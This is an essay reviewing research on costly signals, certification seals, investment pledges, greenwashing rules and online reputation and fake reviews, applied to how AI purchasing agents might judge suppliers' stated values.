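*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested this kind of theory on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. It used historical records to count the constraints and rituals each commune imposed, including rules about food, dress, property, sex and contact with outsiders, and compared that count with how long the commune lasted. Survival is a reasonable stand-in for cooperation, since a commune whose members won't work together soon fails. The count is a cruder measure because it gives celibacy the same weight as giving up coffee, which is far easier.

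Religious communes imposed more than twice as many requirements as secular ones. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number of requirements made no detectable difference to how long secular communes lasted.

The secular result is awkward for the theory, because if a ban on meat keeps free riders out of a religious commune, it should keep them out of a socialist one too. One possible explanation is that religious rules are easier for believers to follow. Sosis (2003), in *Why aren't we all Hutterites?*, builds on William Irons's idea that religious behaviour is a hard-to-fake sign of commitment, and asks how members bear its immediate burdens. Someone who thinks God wants them to pray before dawn gets something in return for the lost sleep that a sceptic doesn't. A secular rule may not separate people in this way, since giving up meat is probably about as hard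 for a hard-working socialist as for a lazy one.

Sosis has also drawn on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who argued that sacred rules are hard to dispute because nobody can test the beliefs behind them. Members of a secular commune can ask what a rule is for and drop it if the answer is poor. If that is why the religious rules lasted, shared belief explains part of what the theory attributes to screening. The secular communes also had fewer requirements, which would make any effect of those requirements harder to detect.

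### Whether the costs revealed commitment or created it

The communes' rules were not randomly assigned, so the devotion of a sect's founders could explain both its harsh rules and its survival for decades. Long survival could also raise the number of rules researchers counted, because a commune that lasted a century had more time to add rules and left more documents recording them.

These sacrifices may also have created commitment. A member who has handed over their property and cut ties with their family has little to go back to, whatever they believed when they joined. Sosis's model suggests why religious groups might require private rituals. Other members can't learn anything from a ritual they never see, so it presumably matters for its effect on the person performing it.

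Iannaccone and other economists tried to isolate the effect of cost in a laboratory. They acknowledge in their account (Oxford University Press, 2013) that critics attribute groups that impose costs on their members to indoctrination, coercion or unusual tastes, so their experiment left out ideology and close personal contact. Players divided money between themselves and a group, and could choose to join groups whose members accepted a lower return on the money they kept. Free riders tended to avoid those groups. Those who joined also had more reason to contribute, because keeping the money paid less. Pointless costs can therefore screen people even without religion, but part of the extra cooperation came from the changed incentives.

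*Does It Pay To Pray?* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003) reports field experiments in religious and secular Israeli kibbutzim. Religious men, who are expected to pray together daily, cooperated more than religious women or secular members of either sex. Religious belief alone doesn't explain the difference, since the religious women shared it. But daily prayer brings the men together as well as being a costly sign, and the more cooperative men may attend more often.

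A later study of modern communes casts doubt on the broader claim that religion helps communes survive. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, analysed 454 American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after 1995. A commune's population, age and land ownership did predict survival. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, which was about the number of requirements in communes of a different century. Controlling for age may also hide some of the benefit of strict rules if those rules helped communes last. Still, communes can survive for reasons unrelated to their members' commitment, such as owning land.

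### What a taxi driver can see

Commune members can watch a newcomer for months, but a taxi driver may have only a few seconds to decide whether to accept a passenger. In *Streetwise*, Gambetta and Hamill (2005) studied how drivers make that decision in Belfast, where passengers might be sectarian gunmen, and in New York, where they might be robbers. They interviewed about 45 drivers and dispatchers in Belfast and 63 drivers in New York. They also rode with drivers and talked to passengers, including three robbers and ten people in Belfast who had run off without paying.

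In their example, a good passenger is worth 3 to the driver, a bad one −3 and a refusal 0, so the driver should accept anyone who is more likely good than bad. If a bad passenger might kill the driver, the loss is far greater. If a bad passenger is worth −300, the driver should stop only when at least 99% sure that the passenger is good.

The *property* a taxi driver cares about is different from the *sign* that stands for it. The property might be honesty, or being too busy or too rich to bother robbing a taxi. The driver can't see it and has to infer it from signs such as the passenger's age, clothes and manner, and then has to judge whether those signs are genuine.

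A driver can therefore misjudge a passenger in several ways. They may care about a property that has nothing to do with danger. They may misread a sign, as when people in Northern Ireland believe that Catholics have close-set eyes. Or they may rely on a sign that is informative but easy to fake. A driver can learn something about ordinary passengers from a cross on a necklace, but a gunman can buy one too.

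The egg buyer can make the same mistakes. A supplier's promise is a sign of its values, and its values are only a rough guide to how its hens live. A sincere supplier may still treat its hens badly through incompetence, so even a perfect test of sincerity would leave the buyer with some risk.

### Clusters, questions and copies

According to Gambetta and Hamill, a smile, a business suit or a skullcap did not reassure drivers by itself, since any criminal could wear one. A suit was more reassuring outside a business address, and a skullcap outside a synagogue. Möllering (2006), reviewing the book, notes that drivers also preferred women to men, older people to younger ones, known passengers to strangers, and people who phoned for a taxi to people who hailed one. Some signs depended heavily on the setting. Belfast drivers were suspicious of sober passengers on a Saturday night, and New York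 drivers particularly dreaded teenage girls.

Drivers combined these signs. The Times Literary Supplement's *Entry Points* reports that they usually needed at least two or three bad ones before refusing a fare. Combining signs makes mimicry harder if each one takes separate effort to fake. If a robber has a 30% chance of passing each of three independent tests, he passes all three less than 3% of the time. An AI seller's pledge, ethics policy and friendly conversation don't give the same protection, because one language model can write them all.

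Belfast drivers also questioned passengers they were unsure about. They knew which streets, pubs and clubs were Catholic and which were Protestant, so a stranger posing as a local could easily slip up. The test relied on knowledge that people pick up by living somewhere, so it would be much weaker against a language model, which may be able to name the pubs without belonging to either community.

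Honest passengers sometimes used signs that were easy to mimic too. The Black academic Lawrence Otis Graham waved a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* to get New York taxis to stop. A robber could do the same, so the newspaper was weak evidence that he was honest, but it could persuade a driver to stop and look more closely. A supplier's stated values may likewise give the screening agent a reason to inspect the supplier.

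Robbers copied the signs of a safe passenger that were easy to fake. Passengers learned to wait on well-lit corners because drivers preferred to stop there, and robbers did the same. Phone bookings were harder to fake but didn't guarantee a driver's safety. In December 2000, killers used a bogus call to lure the Belfast driver Trevor Kell to his death. Government inspectors also posed as passengers to catch drivers picking up fares illegally.

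Taxi drivers took down their roof signs because killers could use them to work out a driver's religion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taxi Drivers Brave a Menacing Gauntlet in Belfast's Bomb-Scarred Ghettos of Fear*. One driver, Samuel Bell, had removed his before a gunman shot him in 1991.

### How well the costly-signal reading holds up

The interviews show that drivers noticed whether a sign was easy to fake, as signalling theory predicts, but not that their judgments were correct. The Times Literary Supplement notes that drivers rarely learn whether someone they refused was dangerous, so a mistaken suspicion can last indefinitely. Gambetta and Hamill acknowledge that their method could not properly test the theory, because they had no control over the signs that drivers saw.

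Möllering thinks the theory leaves out too much. Even combinations of signs separated good passengers from bad ones imperfectly, and drivers often said they went by gut feeling. In his view, trust begins when drivers can no longer predict what a passenger will do, and the book doesn't explain how they manage to trust anyway. Gambetta and Hamill reply in effect that gut feelings can follow a logic the driver can't put into words. That seems plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, since almost any successful hunch could count as unconscious signal-reading.

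Screening also excluded honest people. In Social Science Bites' *Diego Gambetta on Signaling Theory* (2021), Gambetta says that even Black drivers in New York wouldn't pick up young Black people, because it was too costly and complicated for them to prove they were genuine passengers. A signal can therefore fail even when mimics can't send it, because some honest people can't send it either. Small suppliers could face the same problem if screening agents insisted on expensive audits.

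Some protections don't require the driver to judge passengers. New York drivers carried little cash, and some taxis had screens between the driver and the passengers. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing found only one well-designed evaluation of a taxi security measure, in which bullet-resistant screens reduced assaults. A purchasing agent could similarly limit its losses by placing small orders or paying on delivery.

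As in Frank's model, mimics come back when people stop checking for them. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) argues that, in equilibrium, the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on what the mimics want. Suppose a driver loses 1 unit by questioning a passenger, which catches half of all mimics, and loses 300 units to each mimic who gets through. Questioning is worthwhile only if more than one passenger in 150 is a mimic, so the rate settles at one in 150, provided that a one-in-two risk of detection deters mimics. If the driver loses only 10 units to each mimic, the rate settles at one in five.

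A screening agent might meet more mimics when it buys eggs than when it signs a large contract, because a bad box of eggs is hardly worth investigating.

### What a firm or an AI agent could give up

Neither study tested firms or software, but a firm could bear a comparable cost by visibly refusing business. Suppose a retailer offers an egg supplier a contract for eggs from caged hens. The contract is worth 10 a year to a supplier that already has cages and 3 to one that would have to build them. Refusing it gains the supplier access to welfare-minded buyers, which is worth 8. A supplier without cages refuses the contract because it gives up only 3 to gain 8, while a mimic with cages accepts because refusing would mean giving up 10 to gain 8.

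That works only if the supplier has to keep refusing. If a single refusal earned five years of trust, a mimic could give up 10 once and collect 40. A mimic can make a one-off sacrifice if it has a long time to recover the loss, or a rich backer who will cover the early losses. The undercover inspectors in Belfast could easily behave like good passengers, since that was their job. Many of the communes' rules were harder to get around because members had to follow them every day.

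Screening agents would also need to know that the offer was real and that the supplier actually refused it. A friendly firm could make a sham offer for the supplier to turn down, or the supplier could turn down a real offer and then accept it through a subsidiary.

An AI agent has fewer obvious things to give up. Requiring it to use computing time would cost matching agents and mimics about the same, so it would reveal nothing about their values. A record of refusing profitable but harmful jobs would be more informative, but the agent's owner loses the income, so the record is evidence mainly about the owner. The owner could also change the agent's instructions the next day, while a commune member who had given away a farm could not undo the sacrifice so easily.

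## Privacy seals and responsible-investment pledges

A counterparty with nothing convincing to give up can still display a badge or sign a public pledge. Websites displayed privacy seals, and fund managers sign the Principles for Responsible Investment. Both let an organisation state its values in a form that strangers recognise, for an annual fee and with little checking. Researchers have compared how participants and non-participants behave, so these are probably the closest human precedents for an AI agent that screens by stated values.

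### Certified and uncertified websites

In the 2000s anyone who registered on eBay saw a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified websites' privacy practices. TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own descriptions of their practices and on user complaints. Edelman (2009) reports in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required a member to change anything in response to any of them. It had revoked two certifications in ten years.

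To find out whether certified sites deserved more trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that had him on its advisory board. Neither visitors nor TRUSTe normally had such evidence. SiteAdvisor's software automatically visited websites, entered a fresh email address into each form it found, and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each download on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched the results to the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, for about half a million of the most visited sites.

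| Group of sites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a signal should raise confidence in a claim only if senders who fit the claim use it more often than those who don't. In the egg market, the worst outcome was that every mimic copied the claim, which left the buyer with the base rate. The TRUSTe seal was worse because it should have lowered a visitor's confidence in a site, from 97.5% to 94.6%.

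Sites that collect email addresses or offer downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, and they may be more eager to get a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only these sites. The link between the seal and bad conduct was weaker but still statistically significant.

TRUSTe objected that an accreditation programme will err towards rating companies as trustworthy, that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way, and that some of the sites Edelman had named were no longer in the programme. SiteAdvisor did penalise conduct that TRUSTe's rules allowed. For example, the certified site Maxmoolah reserved the right to share users' addresses, and one test address registered there received 485 emails a week. But SiteAdvisor applied the same tests to sites without the seal, so the strictness of the tests alone doesn't explain why certified sites did worse.

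BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate. That difference is not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, the published estimate associates the seal with a higher rate of untrustworthiness. The study is therefore better evidence that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem than that its seal was a useful sign of trustworthiness.

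Strict checking also kept BBBOnLine's privacy seal programme small. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and the bureau later closed it to new applicants. The bureau checked members of its reliability seal programme less closely. That programme had some fifty thousand members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal holders.

### Why a lenient badge attracts the wrong applicants

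Economists call it *adverse selection* when an offer mostly attracts the people the other side would least like to deal with. For example, annuities pay a fixed income for life, so they appeal most to healthy people who expect to live long, and these customers cost the insurer the most. A seal that anyone can buy similarly tends to attract the businesses that customers would least like to deal with.

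Suppose an animal-welfare seal costs 3 and the issuer checks nothing. One egg supplier has regular customers who have seen its barns, so the seal would bring it only 2 in extra business. Another has a bad local reputation and would gain 6 from strangers who see the seal and don't check further. Only the second supplier buys the seal. Spence's education signal worked because education was more costly for less able workers. Here the cost is the same for everyone, and the benefit is largest for suppliers that can't earn trust otherwise.

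Inspection can reverse this. If the issuer keeps the fee and turns away nine bad suppliers in ten, the bad supplier would pay 3 for an expected gain of 0.6, so it stays out. Once buyers notice that the seal distinguishes good suppliers from bad ones, it might be worth 5 to the good supplier, which then applies. But an issuer that depends on fees from the firms it certifies loses money whenever it refuses one, at least in the short run.

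Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive, with firms still paying for it, because some visitors are slow to learn to ignore it. TRUSTe started with respectable members, and later members could profit from the reputation they had built. Its archived membership lists fit this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These lists cover all members, including those outside the half million popular sites. This comparison relies on the assumption that sites that behaved badly when SiteAdvisor tested them had also behaved badly in earlier years.

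If an AI agent's language model learned of a badge's good reputation from old web pages, the agent too might keep trusting the badge long after its membership had changed.

### Investors who signed and investors who didn't

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) are six commitments that a group of large investors launched in 2006 with support from the United Nations. Signatories promise, among other things, to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they choose investments. They pay a fee and file a report each year. By the end of 2021 nearly 4,000 organisations had signed, with more than $120 trillion under management. The PRI first expelled signatories for failing its minimum requirements in 2020, when it removed five.

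Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022), in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, compared 684 signatories of a responsible-investment pledge with other institutional investors from 2003 to 2017. They scored each investor's share portfolio by averaging three agencies' ESG ratings of the companies in it. Outside the United States, signatories scored modestly higher than non-signatories, by about 13% of a standard deviation, and improved by about 14% of a standard deviation after signing. In the United States, signatories scored no better than non-signatories and did not improve after signing.

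Signatories also report how much of their shareholding they apply ESG criteria to. Outside the United States, those that reported 100% scored 17% of a standard deviation above non-signatories. American signatories that reported 100% had no better overall scores, although they held fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco, gambling, and oil and gas companies. American signatories that reported no use of ESG criteria, or didn't answer, scored 26% of a standard deviation below investors that had never signed.

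That last group resembles TRUSTe seal holders. The low scores were concentrated among firms that had recently earned poor returns, served retail customers or joined in 2013 or later. American signatories attracted more new money than non-signatories, and the group with no reported ESG criteria attracted the most. Outside the United States, signing brought no extra money, so opportunists had less reason to sign, which may be why the pledge was more informative there.

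Gibson Brandon and colleagues also consider explanations other than mimicry. American fund managers were unsure whether the law allowed them to weigh ESG issues on behalf of their clients. Britain's Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, addressed the same doubt in 2013 by stating that British law did allow it. British signatories then improved their scores relative to British non-signatories. So some American signatories may have been sincere when they signed but held back for fear of a lawsuit.

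*Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2021) compared 448 actively managed American mutual funds, from 86 firms, before signing a responsible-investment pledge and over the six quarters after. Quarterly net inflows were higher after signing, by 4.9% of a fund's assets. The funds' ESG scores did not improve on any of three agencies' ratings, and the funds did not shift towards higher-rated shares. They weren't already better than other funds when they signed, which rules out the explanation that they had little left to improve.

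Quantitative funds were a partial exception. Kim and Yoon, who identified them rather crudely as funds holding more than 100 stocks, found that they improved slightly by buying shares with high ESG ratings. A rule-based fund can add a rating to its formula fairly easily, whereas a manager who picks stocks by judgement has to change how they work.

These results depend on ratings that often differ between agencies. In the same data, fund scores from two of the agencies, MSCI and Sustainalytics, had a correlation of only 0.07. A manager could also sincerely follow a standard that none of the agencies measures, or press companies to change in private meetings. In the published version, *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG*, Kim and Yoon (2023) accept that a reader could reasonably see greenwashing in the findings, but add that outcome measures may miss some real efforts.

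Hedge funds disclose less than mutual funds, so a mimic runs less risk there. Liang, Sun and Teo (2022), in *Responsible Hedge Funds*, matched 307 hedge fund firms to the list of PRI signatories, using data from 2006 to 2019. Signatories' funds had risk-adjusted returns 2.45 percentage points a year lower than those of other hedge funds, but they attracted 19.7% more new money a year.

The shortfall came from signatories that held shares with low ESG scores. Their funds trailed those of non-signatories with low scores by 7.72 percentage points a year, while signatories with high scores did about as well as non-signatories with high scores. The low-scoring signatories also disclosed more regulatory actions and investment violations, and their reported returns showed more of the patterns that can indicate false reporting. Even so, investors put as much money into their funds as into those of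 the high-scoring signatories.

The pledge is therefore informative to a screening agent that can see what a fund owns, because a fund with low-rated holdings was a worse prospect if it had signed than if it had not. The agent should probably treat a record that contradicts a counterparty's stated values as worse than the same record without the statement.

Outside pressure seems to have helped. Several countries adopted stewardship codes, which push fund managers to be more open and to limit conflicts of interest. In the three months after a code came in, signatories' ESG scores rose and their returns lagged by less. Liang and colleagues point out that lack of skill doesn't easily explain this, since a new code wouldn't make a manager better at picking investments.

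### When silence becomes bad news

Seals and pledges reduce a complicated record to a yes or no. A buyer may do better by looking at the record itself, for reasons given in Grossman's and Milgrom's work on verifiable evidence.

Suppose five egg suppliers have welfare scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Each can prove its score to the buyer or stay silent, but none can fake a score. The buyer pays a supplier its proven score and pays each silent supplier the average score of the silent group. If nobody discloses, each gets 6. The supplier with 10 can do better by disclosing, so it does. The average of the other four is 5, so the suppliers with 8 and 6 disclose too. That leaves an average of 3, so the supplier with 4 discloses. Only the supplier with 2 has no reason to disclose, and the buyer can infer its score from its silence.

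All the information comes out, although every supplier wants the highest possible price. With cheap talk, all five would claim a 10.

Disclosure also has to be cheap. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and that proving one costs 1. Suppliers above 2 pay for the proof and the rest stay silent, since a supplier at exactly 2 nets 1 either way. If the proof costs 3, only suppliers above 6 disclose. The silent group then includes some fairly good suppliers along with all the bad ones, and the buyer can't tell them apart.

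The third condition is that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose disclosure is free, scores are spread as before, and half the buyers treat a silent supplier as average and pay it 5. Suppliers scoring below about 3.3 will then stay silent. If all buyers treat silence this way, the bottom half of suppliers will stay silent.

The PRI is a fairly clear case of this third condition failing. It publishes most of its signatories' answers online, yet American signatories that reported no use of ESG criteria drew the largest inflows. Their clients presumably saw that a firm had signed but didn't read its report.

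### What AI readers would change

*Agentic Shopping Makes Conscious Consumerism Actually Work* relies on the same reasoning. It argues that companies disclose little today because hardly anyone would read their disclosures. When few companies report, secrecy looks normal, and a company that reports exposes its flaws for no reward. Once agents read everything, the best companies would report first, and buyers would start to treat silence from the others as a bad sign.

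The claim about reading seems right, since an agent could go through thousands of PRI reports and notice each blank answer. Disclosure could also become cheaper if farms install cameras and sensors anyway to improve efficiency and animal health, as the essay expects.

Agents can read a signatory's report, but they can't verify its claims by reading alone, and the PRI encourages outside audits without requiring them. If agents began to avoid signatories that report using no ESG criteria, those signatories could report full use instead. The agents would then lose the blank answers that identified the worst group without gaining a useful signal, because American signatories that already report full use score no better overall than non-signatories.

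Agents might also misread silence, especially when companies choose their own topics. A company that doesn't report how many hens died last year may be hiding a bad number, or may never have thought to include one. An agent can largely solve this by asking every supplier the same specific question and assuming the worst of any that won't answer. But it also has to know that the supplier has the evidence. Otherwise, it would exclude a small farm that treats its hens well but has no cameras to record footage.

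### Rules on environmental claims

Legislators can set penalties for claims that buyers can't check. The European Union's directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition has applied since 27 September 2026. According to *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force* (Segal, 2026), it bans unproven generic claims such as "environmentally friendly" and claims of climate neutrality that depend on carbon offsets. It also requires far more of companies that advertise a future climate target than the PRI asked of its signatories. These companies must publish a realistic plan with deadlines and resources, and have an independent expert verify it.

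The directive also requires sustainability labels to come from a public authority or rest on a certification scheme. According to the European Union's summary, an independent third party must oversee the process. This addresses the weakness that Edelman found in TRUSTe. The European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* (2026) reports that the EU has 230 ecolabels and that almost half have very weak verification or none. Firms can presumably still look for the most lenient scheme that qualifies.

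The label rule covers social as well as environmental labels, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, so it would probably apply to a hen-welfare badge on the egg supplier's box. A sentence on the product page about putting hens first is not an environmental claim, so it falls under the older, more general law against misleading consumers.

The EU had planned a second directive on how companies should substantiate green claims, but effectively paused the work in 2025 over concerns about the burden on small businesses. Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, writes that companies therefore can't make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove true ones. If proof is expensive or uncertain, some honest companies will probably stop making claims, just as the fairly good suppliers stayed silent when proving a score cost 3.

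Enforcement is at an early stage. Two days before the rules applied, Greenpeace announced a complaint to the European Commission about Austria's version, which lets shops keep selling goods that are already produced, with their old green claims, for another three years. Greenpeace's *EmpCo* (2026) calls this a clear breach of EU law. In Germany, the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe plans to keep spot-checking companies and products and to take legal action over violations, according to its press release *DUH begrüßt neue EU-Richtlinie EmpCo gegen Greenwashing*. Neither is a ruling against a company, but checks like these make a false claim riskier.

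In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides treat general environmental claims as presumptively misleading. The EU goes somewhat further, according to JD Supra, and prohibits such claims unless the company has support for them.

The EU directive applies only to dealings between businesses and consumers, as the European Outdoor Group, a trade body, explains in its summary of the Commission's guidance. The new rules therefore prohibit the egg supplier from making an unsupported green claim on a box in a shop, but not from making the same claim to a supermarket chain's purchasing agent.

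## Ratings and fake reviews in online marketplaces

A supplier writes its own pledge, but its ratings come from people who have dealt with it. To earn a long run of good ratings honestly, a mimic has to keep serving customers as well as a matching supplier would, which takes far more effort than copying a pledge. A record of conduct should therefore be harder to fake than stated values. But some mimics can abandon a bad record or buy a good one, and customers may never see the conduct that a screening agent is trying to assess.

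### What a good record earned on eBay

The auction site eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other after an auction, with 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. Each listing showed the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. Comparing sellers with different scores doesn't show what the score is worth, because experienced sellers also tend to write better listings and answer questions faster.

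In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had one dealer sell under several identities. John Swanson, a co-author who sold vintage postcards, had a feedback score above 2,000 and one negative rating. He prepared 200 matched pairs of lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his established identity and which under one of seven new ones. Buyers got the same service either way. The established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established identity an estimated 8.1% more, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 18%.

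The researchers then used fictitious accounts to buy from three of the new identities and leave one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. Across 35 more pairs of lots, the complaints made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay. The test was small, and bidders had to click through from the listing to see the complaints.

Bidders who ignored such complaints were probably making a mistake. Resnick and colleagues also report that, in a day of eBay transactions from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no blemish received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their sales. For sellers with exactly one earlier blemish, the figure was 2.5%, though that is only 7 of 280 sales. One blemish hardly mattered in a long record. Sellers with at least 500 positive ratings had no trouble in 658 sales, nearly half of them by sellers with one blemish. A screening agent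 can read every seller's full history, so it could use information that human bidders missed.

Other evidence suggests that buyers do respond to complaints. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found that a seller's sales went from growing by 5% a week to shrinking by 8% a week after the first negative rating. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and reduced sales growth much less. Sellers may take less care once their record is spoiled, or buyers may complain more readily once someone else has.

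Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have been taking advantage of a good reputation they no longer needed. Others may have been failing, shipping late and then closing. In either case, a good record was a less reliable guide to the seller's final deals, and buyers can't easily tell which deals those will be.

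### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

A seller with a bad record may leave and come back under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) examined what happens when new identities are free.

Suppose an egg supplier earns 3 from an honest order and 8 from taking the money and sending bad eggs. If buyers treat new suppliers as well as old ones, the supplier can cheat, register again and earn 8 every time. Suppose instead that buyers give every newcomer worse terms, which cost the newcomer 6 in total before it is established. An established supplier would gain 5 by cheating but would then have to pay the 6 again, so it stays honest. Honest newcomers also have to pay the 6.

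Friedman and Resnick model this as a prisoner's dilemma between randomly paired players. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 2 from a cooperator, who loses 1, and two defectors earn nothing. In each round a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. If nobody can change identity, players can punish anyone who defects, and nearly everyone cooperates. With free identities, newcomers have to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. The average payoff per round is then

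**1 − α / (2 − α)**

The loss is about 5% of what full cooperation would earn if players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), and about 14% if they stay for four. It therefore grows with turnover, which could be high among AI agents that owners create for short tasks.

A society could avoid distrusting newcomers if everyone agreed to stop cooperating as soon as anyone defected. But then a single malicious player or a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does appreciably better than distrusting newcomers.

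The eBay experiment gives a rough estimate of the dues. On a $13 lot, close to the average starting bid, an 8.1% discount is about $1.05. A seller who kept one buyer's $13 and started again under a new name would lose that gain only after about twelve discounted sales. This is a weak deterrent, so eBay presumably also relied on pursuing fraud and on most sellers' honesty.

Distrust can also damage communities where nothing is sold. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 communicated with parents there for months in what turned out to be a scam. Many members stopped posting, and the group began to ask for information to verify that members were parents. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

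### Making a new identity harder to get

An entry fee openly imposes a burden on newcomers, while treating them badly does so indirectly. But a fee that is trivial for a rich cheat can be more than a poor honest supplier can afford. Friedman and Resnick show that there may be no single fee that deters the cheat without excluding the honest supplier.

Their preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given marketplace. An applicant creates a new cryptographic key and sends a disguised version to an intermediary that knows the applicant's real identity. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the disguised key without being able to read it. The applicant then removes the disguise, which leaves the signature intact. Other traders can verify that the key is genuine, but nobody, including the intermediary, can connect it with a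 name. Traders who refuse to use such an identifier give others a reason to distrust them.

For AI agents, the identifier would have to be tied to the owner, since an owner can create any number of agents. Ratings of agents on public ledgers have the same weakness if new accounts are easy to create. Even with an identifier tied to the owner, owners could borrow other people's identities, or set up several companies if each company counted as a separate applicant.

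Sellers can also transfer a good reputation. Friedman and Resnick cite a 1999 model by Steven Tadelis in which skilled traders sell their names to less skilled ones, which weakens reputation as a signal of skill but doesn't destroy it. An AI agent's owner can do something similar without a sale by replacing the model or the prompt and keeping the account, which leaves the new agent with ratings earned by the old one.

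### Fake reviews of hotels and restaurants

A seller can also write its own reviews instead of earning a record or buying someone else's. Researchers can't simply count fake reviews, because the people who write them try to make them look real. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) instead compared two travel sites with different rules. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months.

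Mayzlin and colleagues collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized and large American cities in October 2011. Hotels averaged 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor, where reviews were easier to fake, and 3.95 on Expedia. That gap alone is hard to interpret, because the sites may attract different travellers. They therefore asked whether the gap was larger for hotels whose owners, or whose neighbours' owners, had more reason to cheat.

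They expected small owners to cheat more, because a fake review helps one hotel but exposure can hurt every hotel the owner has. For example, when TripAdvisor found that an executive at an Irish hotel had solicited positive reviews, it put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the group.

The data fitted this reasoning. An independent hotel with a small owner had an estimated seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent had an estimated six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 reviews, of which 37 gave five stars and 30 gave one or two. The estimates are differences between groups of hotels, so they don't show the total number of fakes. They also rely on the assumption that users of the two sites feel the same way about independent hotels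 and their neighbours.

Fake reviews in these numbers change a hotel's average rating by about a tenth of a star. If a hotel's 120 reviews average 3.52 and seven of them are fake five-star reviews, the genuine average is 3.43. If six of the 120 are instead fake one-star reviews posted by rivals, the genuine average is 3.65, so each fake review distorts the rating slightly more.

Expedia's rule made fake reviews more expensive, though perhaps by less than it seems, since a hotel owner who books a room at their own hotel gets most of the money back. The credit card payment may matter more, because it lets the site identify the reviewer.

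Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had marked as suspicious, about 16% of the restaurant reviews in their data. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious praise, and chains were less likely to. Restaurants facing more competition attracted more suspicious criticism. Yelp's software makes mistakes, but Luca and Zervas found support for these results among businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting. A screening agent should therefore be most wary of praise that is part of a short record or arrives soon after a run of complaints.

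### The market for Amazon reviews

Economists have disagreed about whether fake reviews always mislead. As Mayzlin and colleagues explain, a 2006 model by Mayzlin predicts that makers of worse products spend more on fake reviews, which leads buyers to worse choices. In a model by Chrysanthos Dellarocas from the same year, fake reviews can work like advertising and help buyers find the best products, if the makers of those products buy the most reviews.

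*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studies Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. A reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a refund from the seller, so the review comes from a real purchase. The researchers could see in these groups which sellers were buying reviews. They identified about 1,500 of the products by hand, then tracked their ratings, reviews, prices and sales ranks.

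Sellers of many kinds of products bought fake reviews, including for some products that already had many reviews and high ratings, but almost none of the products came from well-known brands. Average ratings and the number of reviews rose significantly, but only briefly. He and colleagues used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to test whether the fake reviews themselves increased sales, and concluded that the effect was large. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, by which time sellers had already benefited.

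After sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. From this, He and colleagues conclude that mostly low-quality products use fake reviews, as Mayzlin's model predicts. Some of the one-star reviews may come from buyers who were angry because the fake reviews had raised their expectations, but the deception harmed those buyers too.

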